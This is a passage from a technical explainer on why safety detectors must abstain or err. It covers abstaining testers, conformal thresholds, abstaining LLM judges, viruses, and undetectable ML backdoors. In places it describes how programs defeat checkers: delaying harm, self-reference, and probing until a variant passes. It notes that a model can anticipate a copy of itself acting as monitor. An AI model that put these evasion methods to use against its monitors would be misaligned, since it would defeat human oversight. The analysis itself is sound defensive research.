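Her wider conclusion, that a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed but not all three, still holds for broad classes of systems. This trilemma follows from Rice's theorem for programs in general, and from the hardness of verification for neural networks, assuming NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. The statistical barrier adds a further limit only for people who can't look inside the system. They include most customers and many outside auditors, who therefore have a good reason to ask for more access.

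Reading the weights could also help estimate failure rates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for calculating a network's average output without running it on sample inputs. The method starts from a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. Parulekar and Liu note that this approach can outperform sampling even for rare events. So far the method's guarantee applies only on average over networks with random weights, in the limit of very wide layers, and trained networks have structure that random weights lack.

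## Building a detector that can answer "don't know"

Sampling gives one failure rate for all the cases a system meets, but doesn't show which ones will go wrong. A detector that can abstain separates the cases it can classify from those it can't. It can therefore be guaranteed to be right whenever it gives a verdict, even for arbitrary programs.

### A tester that is never wrong

A three-way tester is an algorithm that always finishes with "yes", "no" or "don't know", and whose yes and no answers are always correct. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes one for the halting problem:

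1. Run the program on its input and record every configuration it passes through, meaning the values of all its variables and its current position in the code.
2. If the program stops, answer yes.
3. If a configuration repeats, answer no, because the program will go round the same loop forever.
4. If neither has happened after a fixed number of steps, answer "don't know".

A program that switches x between 0 and 1 forever soon repeats a configuration, so the tester correctly answers no, but one that adds 1 to x forever never repeats a configuration, so the tester abstains however high the limit is. Valmari sets the limit at 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input, which is about 10^77 steps when n is 2. A person can still see at once that the counting program never stops, and a programmer could add a rule to the tester for loops with no exit.

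The same method works for disk-wiping if the program takes no input. The tester answers "dangerous" if the program wipes the disk within the limit, "safe" if it stops or repeats a configuration without wiping it, and "don't know" otherwise.

### Why nobody can finish the tester

Adding rules helps, but Valmari gives a short argument that there are always more to add. Any three-way tester for halting must abstain on some program, because otherwise it would be an exact decider, which is impossible. That program either halts or doesn't, so a better tester could store the right answer for it and otherwise behave like the old tester. The better tester must abstain on some other program for the same reason, and the old tester abstained on that one too. Repeating the argument produces an endless list of programs on which the original tester abstains.

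Every tester therefore has infinitely many hard instances, but no instance is hard for every tester. This means that anyone can improve a tester, but not perfect it. A vendor who fixes each example that customers complain about may be making real progress, but the tester will always have hard instances left.

The argument shows that a better tester exists, but not that anyone can identify it. For example, nobody knows the right entry for the Goldbach program from the first section. The argument also doesn't show how common hard instances are, which the next section discusses.

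### Turning "don't know" into a verdict

Sometimes the user has to make a decision, because a server either runs a program or doesn't. Valmari points out that replacing every "don't know" with the same fixed answer turns a three-way tester into a detector that errs in only one direction:

- If the user treats "don't know" as "dangerous", the result is a conservative checker, whose false positives are exactly the safe programs on which the tester abstained.
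- If the user treats "don't know" as "safe", the result is a detector with no false positives, which misses exactly the dangerous programs on which the tester abstained.

A builder can also combine two one-sided detectors into a three-way tester. These could be a conservative checker and a sandbox that runs each program for an hour and raises an alarm if the program tries to wipe the disk. The tester answers "safe" if the checker accepts the program, "dangerous" if the sandbox raises an alarm, and "don't know" otherwise. This is more informative than using the checker alone, which gives the same rejection to a program that wipes the disk and one that is merely hard to analyse.

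### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

People can sometimes solve cases on which a tester abstains, as with the counting program. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that this will always be so for a system that people trust never to be wrong. They show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain.
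- **Trust:** some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** the system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "AGI" for human-level reasoning and "safe" for accurate, meaning only that the system makes no false claims. Readers who know only that title could easily misread the theorem as ruling out harmless AGI.

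The proof uses a program that asks the detector about itself and then does the opposite. Suppose a detector A always finishes and does no harm while running. Here is the program, in a version for disk-wiping:

```
def contrary():
    if A(contrary) == "safe":
        wipe_disk()
```

If A answered "safe", the program would wipe the disk and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "safe", so the program does nothing and is safe. A can't answer "dangerous" either, because that would be false. It has to abstain, even though anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program is safe.

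Without trust in A, people have proved only that the program is safe if A is accurate. Trusting A lets them assume that it is accurate, which completes the proof. Panigrahy and Sharan don't require any particular grounds for this trust, so it could rest on a proof, years of testing, or a mistake. If A is inaccurate, the people who trust it have a short "proof" whose conclusion may be false.

The theorem doesn't show that people have an insight that machines lack. A person can safely declare `contrary` harmless because the program doesn't consult that person. If it did, and wiped the disk whenever the person said "safe", the person would have the same problem as A. A different detector, B, can also give the right answer about `contrary`, which fits Valmari's finding that no instance is hard for every tester. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that developers could add the answer to A, but someone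 could then write a new program that consults the improved A.

The theorem changes very little for a detector that doesn't have to match human reasoning. It identifies a safe program on which the detector must abstain, but such programs had to exist even without this theorem. A gatekeeper that rejects `contrary` rejects a program nobody needs. A single failure is enough to violate the definition of human-level reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show how often a detector must abstain on useful programs. It does show that a detector that is never wrong cannot replace human reviewers on every case they could solve.

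A version of the theorem with time limits is closer to practice. In this version, a program runs A to predict whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If A outputs yes, the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A can't output yes much before step T, because the program would then stop early and the answer would be wrong. So A must either run for almost T steps or abstain, even though a person who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running.

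Panigrahy and Sharan also try relaxing the accuracy requirement. They allow a randomised system to answer "halts" with some probability, as long as this is within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. They then construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate how often it answers "halts". The program loops forever if the estimate is above one half and halts if it is below. To avoid being off by more than 0.25, the system has to abstain on this program every time, even though the program then halts with probability at least 99%.

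This requirement applies to each program separately. The statistical detectors described next escape the result because their error rates are averages over many cases.

### When to abstain

A statistical detector typically gives each program a score, such as an estimated probability that it is dangerous, and abstains if the score is not clear enough. In 1957, while studying machines that read printed characters, C. K. Chow worked out when to abstain. Under his rule, the machine abstains whenever every answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

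Suppose missing a dangerous program costs $10,000, rejecting a safe one costs $100, and sending a program to a reviewer costs $10. If a program is dangerous with probability p, accepting it costs $10,000 × p on average and rejecting it costs $100 × (1 − p). Accepting is cheapest when p is below 0.1%, rejecting is cheapest when p is above 90%, and the detector should abstain in between. This range extends closer to 0% than to 100% because missing a dangerous program costs a hundred times as much as rejecting a safe one.

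Chow's rule gives the lowest possible average cost if the probabilities and costs are right, but often nobody knows the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding what it should cost an autopilot to hand control back to the driver. Developers can set targets instead of costs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this: cap the error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate.

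In both cases, the error rate counts only the cases that the detector answers:

error rate on answered cases = P(the detector answers and is wrong) / P(the detector answers)

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the relationship between this error rate and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. If the score ranks cases well, abstaining on more of them lowers the error rate on the rest.

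A detector can learn from examples and still never be wrong if all the labels are correct and the true rule belongs to a known family. In this case, which El-Yaniv and Wiener study, the detector keeps every rule in the family that fits the examples and answers only when all of those rules agree.

For instance, suppose a company blocks payments above a certain limit, and the detector has to learn the limit from past decisions. If the largest payment the company allowed was $400 and the smallest it blocked was $600, the limit must lie between them. The detector allows payments up to $400, blocks those from $600, and abstains on the rest. Its answers are always right, not just right on average, and more examples can only narrow the gap. But if the company's rule also depends on who receives the money, the assumed family of rules doesn't include it, and the detector can give wrong answers instead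 of abstaining.

### Setting the threshold from held-out data

For a neural network, nobody can list all the rules that fit the examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead take a trained network and use its highest output as a measure of confidence. They run it on labelled examples not used in training, try about a dozen confidence thresholds, and calculate an upper limit on the error rate above each one, much as in the previous section. They then choose the threshold that lets the network answer the most cases while keeping this limit within the target. They also divide the permitted probability of a wrong limit among the thresholds, as a company should when it tests several versions of a system.

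They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Error target | Share of images answered | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| None (no abstention) | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Abstaining on about a fifth of the images therefore removed most of the errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv report these limits at 99.9% confidence, which looks too high for the size of their sample. With the 1% target, the network answered about 3,900 of the 5,000 images used to set the threshold and got about 31 wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.3%, above the target, even without allowing for the several thresholds tried.

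The confidence level accounts for the chance that the held-out sample is unrepresentative, and the error rate is an average over future cases from the same source. Neither applies to a particular image or class. This matters a lot when dangerous programs are rare. If 0.5% of programs are dangerous, a detector that always answers "safe" has a 0.5% error rate and full coverage, so it meets a 1% target.

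#### Conformal methods

A developer who wants to limit missed dangers can set a separate threshold for dangerous programs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, is a simple way to do this. The developer collects 99 dangerous programs that the detector has not seen, scores them, and has the detector accept a new program only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of those 99 scores.

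If a new dangerous program comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector accepts the program only if its score falls in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5% chance. The developer can do the same with 99 safe programs and flag only programs that score above the fifth-highest safe score, which limits false positives to 5% of safe programs.

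The detector abstains on programs whose scores fall between the two thresholds. If the scores separate the groups so well that the thresholds cross, the detector doesn't need to abstain. Scores that separate the groups poorly lead to many abstentions, but they don't affect the 5% limits.

These limits average over both the new program and the 99 programs the developer collected, so an unlucky collection can leave the detector with a higher miss rate for as long as it is used. With 99 programs, about one collection in ten gives a true miss rate above 8%. Developers can guard against this by using a confidence limit, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, but the detector will then abstain more often.

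### When new cases differ from old ones

All these thresholds rely on future cases resembling the held-out ones. The attacker from the previous section, who keeps resubmitting one program that gets through, breaks this assumption. Each copy looks ordinary, so nothing about it would make a detector that examines one program at a time abstain.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show that a detector can still limit its errors if it sees new inputs in batches before answering. It doesn't need labels for them. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

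1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

This works because the true rule is a possible rival. The classifier gets every training example right, so the true rule agrees with it on all of them. If the classifier were wrong on many of the new inputs it would still answer, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. So when the search ends, few errors can remain, even if an attacker who knows everything about the classifier chose the new inputs.

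The guarantee limits how often Rejectron would abstain on inputs from the training source. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on other inputs from that source. The guarantee can't limit how often Rejectron abstains on the new inputs, because abstaining on all of them may be the right response to an attack.

Rejectron needs a large amount of data. Suppose the detector compares a weighted sum of nine features with a threshold, and has a million training examples and a million new inputs. The formula of Goldwasser and colleagues then gives 95% confidence that it errs on at most 6.8% of the new inputs and abstains on at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. The 6.8% is a share of all new inputs, including those on which Rejectron abstains. If it abstained on 90% of the new inputs, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong. Reducing both limits tenfold takes about a hundred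 times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

They also assume that the true rule doesn't change and belongs to the family that the algorithm searches. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined rate of errors and abstentions can't fall much below the square root of 1%, which is about 10%. For large neural networks, which can fit almost any set of examples, the formula gives no useful limit.

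One small experiment with handwritten letters simulated a spammer who repeated the inputs that a classifier got wrong. Another added capital letters to the inputs of a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. A version of the algorithm that needs no labels was highly accurate on the inputs it answered, and it abstained mostly on the spammer's inputs and the capitals.

A simpler option is to decide whether to use the detector on the new data. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), an algorithm compares the training data with unlabelled new data and either rejects all the new data or produces a classifier with low error on it. The algorithm must accept, with high probability, when both sets come from the same source, which prevents it from rejecting everything. Since real data never match exactly, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies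 algorithms that must also accept when the source has changed only moderately.

### Language models that judge and abstain

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, and such a judge can abstain too. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad built one that decides whether answers to factual questions are correct (*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, 2026). It first relies on what the model already knows. If the model is not confident enough, the system runs a web search, gives the model the top three results, and asks again. If the model is still not confident enough, the system abstains. Badshah and colleagues set both confidence thresholds using questions with known answers.

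They tested four judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four collections. Coverage depended heavily on the error target. These are the figures for Qwen3-14B, the largest judge, when it assessed answers from a smaller model:

| Question collection | Coverage at a 5% error target | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
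| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% |

At the 5% target, the judge left most questions unanswered, and on Natural Questions it answered almost none. The previous section's study of certificates for abstaining models found the same pattern. Abstaining can identify the cases where a judge is already reliable, but it doesn't increase their number.

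The web search let the judges answer many more questions at the same error target. With a 20% target, it raised the coverage of Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%. But it also lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases, so the system needs a separate threshold after the search.

The average error rate stayed within the target in every combination of judge, model and question collection, and also when Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for one judge three months later and got many different pages. The proof is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas Badshah and colleagues chose the best of many pairs in their main experiments. They also describe a stricter version that corrects for this choice.

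These experiments don't show how well an abstaining judge would detect danger. They concern factual questions, nobody was trying to deceive the judge, and another language model supplied the "correct" labels by comparing each answer with a reference. A monitor for dangerous actions would need its own held-out set, with enough dangerous actions to set a threshold.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees for language-model judges cover only choices between two options and assume that a judge agrees with people more often when it is more confident. With many options, the judge's probability is spread across them, and higher confidence no longer reliably means more agreement. The earlier guarantees can therefore cover a monitor that separates safe actions from dangerous ones, but not one that has to pick the worst of 20 actions.

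### What to do with the abstentions

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 programs, of which 50 are dangerous. It declares 8,000 safe and abstains on 2,000, including all 50 dangerous ones. The user has three simple options:

| What the user does with the 2,000 | Safe programs blocked | Dangerous programs let through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 1,950 | 0 | None |
| Accept them all | 0 | 50 | None |
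| Review 200 a day | 0, if the reviewers make no mistakes | 0, if the reviewers make no mistakes | Ten days |

The detector is right about all 8,000 programs it classifies, so its vendor can truthfully advertise 80% coverage and no errors. But a user who accepts the programs it abstains on gets the same result as one who has no detector, because those programs include all the dangerous ones and the error rate leaves them out.

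Dangerous programs are rare and often unusual, so a detector trained mostly on safe ones may be least certain about them. If attackers learn that programs get through when the detector abstains, they only have to make a dangerous program hard to judge rather than make it look safe.

Buyers should therefore ask for separate coverage figures for safe and dangerous programs. In the example, the detector answers on 80% of the safe programs and none of the dangerous ones. The user can also review a random sample of the abstentions. A sample of 200 takes one day to review and would contain five dangerous programs on average, with about a 0.5% chance of containing none. Reviewing the 200 easiest cases instead would reveal much less.

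Reviewing everything is slow even when reviewers are reliable. The 1,950 safe programs wait about five days on average, and if a new batch of the same size arrives every week, the queue never clears. A later section covers the cost of this work and its effect on reviewers.

The user can shorten the queue by passing the abstentions to a slower detector that works differently, as Badshah and colleagues do with the web search. If it resolves three-quarters of them, 500 programs remain, and the reviewers need two and a half days. The user can also ask authors to simplify their programs or supply proofs. Another option is to run the remaining programs in a sandbox where the disk command has no effect. Any program that can do its job there doesn't need a verdict.

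Whatever the user chooses, some programs may still be waiting for review when a deadline arrives, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to them. If the system accepts them automatically, an attacker can get a dangerous program through by keeping the reviewers busy with other programs the detector can't classify.

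## How often detectors fail on random programs and on programs written to defeat them

Every detector has infinitely many programs it fails on, but that doesn't show how often anyone will meet one. Theorists have studied this mainly for the halting problem. They work out the share of all programs of a given size on which a tester fails, and how that share changes as programs get longer. Some theorems imply that almost every program is easy, and others that a fixed share stays hard for every tester. These results are consistent because they concern different programming languages.

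### Languages in which almost every program is easy

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that a simple test settles almost every case of the halting problem for one common kind of Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simplified computer whose head moves along a tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The machine is in one of n states at each step. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be a special halting state. In this version, the tape has a left-hand end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the computation stops without reaching the halting state.

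The table has 2n entries, each with 4(n + 1) possible values, so there are 20,736 machines with two states and about 17 million with three. Choosing a machine at random is equivalent to filling in each entry at random when the machine first needs it. Each time the machine enters a new state, the head is therefore equally likely to go left or right. George Pólya's 1921 work on random walks implies that a head that keeps moving this way eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1. If the machine has enough states, the head will probably fall off before the machine enters any state twice.

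The tester runs the machine for n steps and abstains if it has neither halted nor fallen off by then. As n grows, the share of machines on which the tester abstains approaches zero, but slowly. By a rough calculation, about 85% of machines with 1,000 states fall off before repeating a state, and that figure reaches 99% only at nearly 50 million states.

Nearly all the machines that this test settles crash because the head falls off the end of the tape. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head can't fall off. For machines with such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% are easy to settle. The instruction tables of these machines never mention the halting state, so the machines never halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether a test could settle a much larger share.

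Valmari shows how the choice of language can produce results like this. He invents SpaciousC++, a version of C++ in which a program runs normally if the first half of its text is spaces and halts at once otherwise. Programmers can convert any C++ program by putting enough spaces in front of it. But very few long programs start with that many spaces, so a tester can answer "don't know" for those and "halts" for all the others. Its failure rate approaches zero as programs get longer, even though it abstains on every program that runs normally.

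Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", and ordinary programming languages have anomalies too. Almost no random string of characters is a valid C++ program, so a tester that only tries to compile the text classifies nearly every string. Nearly all long texts that do compile contain comments, which don't affect what the program does.

Likewise, if 95% of the programs in a benchmark crash as soon as they start, a detector that recognises only crashes can achieve 95% coverage with no errors.

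### Languages in which a fixed share stays hard

Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that how often a tester fails also depends on how the programs are numbered. The share of programs a tester fails on approaches 100% for every tester under one numbering, but approaches zero for some tester under another. She got more meaningful results by ruling out wasteful numberings.

*Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) gives simpler proofs of such results. Its programs are strings of bits that take no input. A language is optimal if, for every output, its shortest program is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program in any other language. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because the padding doubles the length of every program.

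In an optimal language, no tester's failure rate can approach zero. The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt, called H. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs side by side until H of them had halted, and would then know that the rest never halt. They could then find an output that none of the programs produces. If a program much shorter than n bits could compute H, adding these steps would give a program still shorter than n bits that prints this output, which is a contradiction. So it takes about n bits to describe H.

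Suppose a tester failed on only one in 2^d of these programs. Counting its "halts" answers would give H with a small error, and about n − d more bits would correct it. If d were large, those bits and a short description of the tester would together describe H in noticeably fewer than n bits, which is impossible. So d can't be large, and the failure rate can't fall below some positive level.

How strong this conclusion is depends on the tester and the language. In these results of Bienvenu and colleagues, the failure rate counts all programs up to a given length:

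- Every tester's failure rate eventually stays above some positive level, but a better tester may have a lower level.
- One level applies to all testers, but a tester that may give wrong answers is certain to reach it only at infinitely many lengths. It may do better in between.
- For testers that are never wrong, one level applies at every sufficiently great length, provided that the language meets a stricter condition. For any other language, there must be an algorithm that translates all its programs into this one, adding at most a fixed number of bits.

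The share of hard cases can be above zero and still too low for anyone to notice. Valmari proves a similar result for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files. His proof guarantees a share of 1 in 2 × 256^(k + 1), where k is the length in characters of a particular program that generates and runs other C++ programs. Even if k were only 1,000, the guaranteed share would be about 1 in 10^2,411. The true share may be far higher, but the proof doesn't rule out a share so low that nobody would ever meet a hard case by chance.

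### Waiting for something to happen

A detector that watches a program run must eventually stop watching. If programs rarely wait long before doing harm, one that has run long enough without doing any is probably harmless. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay try to prove a similar claim about halting.

Some statistical detectors assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For a chosen error rate, such as one in a million, a computer can then find a time T such that a program still running at T has less than that chance of halting later. This result follows almost immediately from the assumption, because any probability distribution gives very long times a small total probability. The true distribution of halting times isn't computable, because anyone who could compute it would know when to stop waiting and could solve the halting problem.

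Calude and Stay give another argument for their assumption. The time at which a program halts can be described as "run this program and count the steps", so a short program can't halt at a time that has no short description. Most large numbers have no short description, so beyond a certain threshold, the times at which a program of a given length could halt make up a vanishing share of all times.

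The argument shows that the program almost certainly won't halt at a late moment picked at random, but it may still be likely to halt at some late moment. For example, a programmer who wants a program to wait is likely to choose a number like 10^100, which is enormous but has a very short description.

The threshold is also far too large to reach in practice. Calude and Stay mention a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, and the threshold for a program of that length is more than 10^2,000 steps. They acknowledge that the threshold depends on the choice of machine, and that an artificial machine can make it very small for one chosen program.

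### A simulation with 2.2 million programs

Pérez-Acle generated and ran 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with one forbidden instruction. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe.

He then tried a detector that runs each program for a fixed number of steps and accepts it if nothing forbidden has happened. For the longest programs, the results were:

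| Steps run | Share of unsafe programs accepted |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

With 64 steps, the detector missed just two programs in the whole collection.

The 8-step test missed no unsafe programs with four instructions, but its miss rate rose steadily with program length. A test long enough for today's programs may therefore be too short for longer ones. The number of steps needed grew slowly, however. Among unsafe programs, 99% of those with four instructions broke the rule within 3 steps, and 99% of those with 24 instructions did so within 21.

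These figures leave out every program whose status Pérez-Acle couldn't establish. Some of those programs might break the rule after running for a very long time, so the result of no misses at 128 steps applies only to programs whose status is known. The programs are also unlike real ones because their instructions were chosen at random. Real programs often wait on purpose, for example until a nightly backup is due.

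The test for the secrecy rule runs a program with each of two secrets and flags any difference in what it publishes. Running programs for more than 64 steps did not lower the test's false-positive rate, which stayed between 0.03% and 0.37% of safe programs, depending on program length. At 1,024 steps, all 5,433 false positives were programs that published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other whenever the test stopped. A builder who sees a false-positive rate level off like this should change the comparison instead of running the test for longer.

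### Programs that contradict their checker

These figures are averages over programs that nobody designed to defeat a detector. A programmer can defeat the 128-step test by putting a loop that counts to 1,000 before the forbidden instruction. Better detectors are harder to defeat, but computability theory provides a method that works against all of them.

The previous section described a program that runs a detector on the program's own text and wipes the disk if the answer is "safe". The program can obtain its own text by storing a template of itself as data and rebuilding the full text from that. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) shows that this is possible in any general-purpose language.

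Pérez-Acle uses a variant of this program against conservative checkers. Suppose a checker accepts a program only if there is a certificate, such as a proof, that the program never wipes the disk. The checker's search for a certificate may go on for ever. The variant does the same search itself:

```
def omitted():
    for c in all_possible_certificates:
        if checker_accepts(own_text, c):
            wipe_disk()
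```

If a certificate for this program existed, the program would find it and wipe the disk, so the checker would have certified a dangerous program. A sound checker never does that, so no certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and never wipes the disk, but the checker never accepts it, even though it is safe.

For every sound checker, there is a safe program that it fails to accept, made of the checker's own code and a fixed wrapper. If the checker is n bits long, the program is n bits plus the length of the wrapper. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four small checkers, 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added about 940 characters each time. None of the checkers accepted the program built from its code, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

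A vendor can't avoid this by adding more rules, because the program that the checker rejects grows only as fast as the checker. But nobody needs that program, as with the one in the previous section.

A detector that isn't sound can make worse mistakes than one that is. A trained classifier that always gives a verdict is wrong about the previous section's program whichever verdict it gives, and if it calls the program safe, someone who runs it loses a disk.

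#### The price of a time limit

If the rule is only that a program must not wipe the disk in its first T steps, a checker can always decide this by running the program for T steps. The self-referring program shows that no checker that is always correct can be much faster than this on every program.

As in the previous section's version with a time limit, if the checker gives its verdict well before step T, the program still has time to make that verdict wrong. The checker must therefore spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

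The program's text hardly grows with T, because it only has to contain the number T. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a billion adds six digits to the text and multiplies the checker's work by about a million. In the worst case, an always-correct check before the program starts saves almost no time compared with a sandbox that runs the program for T steps and blocks the forbidden command. A checker that is faster on every program has to abstain or make mistakes on some.

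Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one checker that ran each program for the full limit was right about its own adversary every time, and the other seven were wrong about theirs every time. One of the seven ran the program for half the limit, another searched the text for the forbidden command, and a third judged programs by their length. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the half-limit checker gave its verdict after 513 steps, and its adversary broke the rule at step 515.

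Surprisingly, even the one checker of the seven that tossed a coin was never right, probably because the simulation used reproducible coin tosses, which the adversary could repeat. If the adversary couldn't predict the coin, the checker would be right about half the time.

### What the opponent needs to know

These adversarial programs contain a complete copy of the checker. That is realistic if the checker is open source or runs on the user's own computer, but less so if it runs on a company's server. Keeping the checker secret makes it harder to write a program that contradicts it, but an opponent has other ways to defeat it.

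The simplest way for a program to defeat a test of fixed length is to wait until the test ends. The program can count to a large number before it acts, and its author needs only a rough idea of how long the test runs to choose a large enough number.

Another option is to make the forbidden action depend on an unsolved problem, as the Goldbach program from the first section does without referring to any detector. Pérez-Acle ran it under tests of up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to about 2 million, and every test accepted it. For comparison, he wrote a similar program based on a false claim, that every square is below one million. It broke the rule at step 1,001, so the longer tests caught it. A conservative checker would reject both programs because it can't prove either safe. Only detectors that treat inactivity as evidence of safety accept such programs.

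Valmari's proof for C++ contains a single program that is hard for every tester and can be written without knowing anything about them. The program uses the length of its input to choose an entry from a list of all programs. It runs that entry as a tester on the program itself, then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. Every tester is on the list, so every tester fails at infinitely many input lengths. But a tester of 1,000 characters comes so late in the list that the input's length would be a number with thousands of digits, and no computer could store an input that long.

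Opponents often learn about a detector by submitting variants of a program until one passes, which requires no access to the detector's code. A language model has a further advantage when a copy of it reviews its programs, because it can estimate the verdict by judging each program itself before submitting it.

Developers can at least make self-reference impractical, because a program can't run a checker that needs more time or memory than the program is allowed. Pérez-Acle proves a related result, that a checker which is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than roughly m bits. So when a checker uses a large neural network to judge small scripts, there is little risk that a script will contain the network, though the sandbox must also prevent scripts from calling it. A script can still defeat the checker by delaying its harmful behavior or making that behavior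 depend on an unsolved problem, and an attacker can still try different scripts until one passes.

### Computer viruses as a test case

In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987), Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. He proved that no algorithm can identify all viruses without error. His proof describes a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the result is "not a virus", and does nothing if the result is "virus", so the detector is wrong in either case.

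Cohen's proof needs a different program for each detector. David Chess and Steve White of IBM strengthened the result in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000). They described a virus that rewrites itself as it spreads, producing a family of variants that includes, for every possible detector, one that the detector gets wrong. No detector can therefore recognise every variant without also flagging some program that carries no virus, even if any answer is accepted for programs infected with other viruses. Each variant is still easy for some detector, as the previous section's argument about hard instances requires.

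Chess and White correctly expected their result to have little immediate effect on practical virus detection. Antivirus products don't attempt the perfect detection that Cohen ruled out. Early products checked whether a file contained pieces of code from known viruses, which is a property of its text. Later products also run suspicious files in a sandbox, watch how programs behave, and use trained classifiers. In regular tests by laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, leading products typically stop more than 95% of malicious programs.

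The laboratories can test only with malicious programs that somebody has already identified, and new ones are harder to detect. In *CloudAV* (2008), Jon Oberheide, Evan Cooke and Farnam Jahanian ran several antivirus engines on 7,220 malicious programs collected over a year. Together the engines detected 98% of them. Their combined coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's, so a single engine must have missed many of them.

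Products do even worse when someone deliberately disguises a virus. Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha reported in 2003 that very simple rewriting got known viruses past all three commercial scanners they tried, without changing the viruses' behaviour. Criminals also test their programs before releasing them. An online service called Scan4You let them check files against dozens of antivirus products without alerting the manufacturers, until a US investigation shut it down. A jury convicted one of its operators in 2018. Because of this testing, a product's 99% detection rate on last month's viruses does not predict how often it will detect programs already tested against it.

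Antivirus false positives also cause harm. In April 2010, a McAfee update identified an essential Windows file as a virus, and many computers restarted repeatedly until someone repaired them by hand.

Antivirus software is useful despite its misses because companies can update their products to detect each new virus once somebody reports it, and because most victims can recover. That approach is unsuitable for detecting irreversible actions, because the first program the detector misses may do all the damage.

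### What cryptography adds

Most of the adversaries described so far are crude or artificial. Cryptographers study problems that are easy to create but believed to be infeasible to solve. Their results show that if certain problems of this kind really are infeasible, an opponent could produce hard cases at will against any detector with a realistic amount of computing power. Nobody has proved that these problems are infeasible, but years of attempts to solve them have failed.

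Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly adds a backdoor. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and a customer who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

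That result doesn't protect the backdoor from a customer who can inspect the classifier's internals. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that for certain simple networks whose weights are mostly random, even having the complete network and its training data wouldn't help the customer detect the backdoor. For one type of network, the result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. Neither result rules out defences that work without detection. If small changes to an input shouldn't affect the correct answer, a user can sometimes disable a backdoor by averaging the classifier's answers over random variations of the input.

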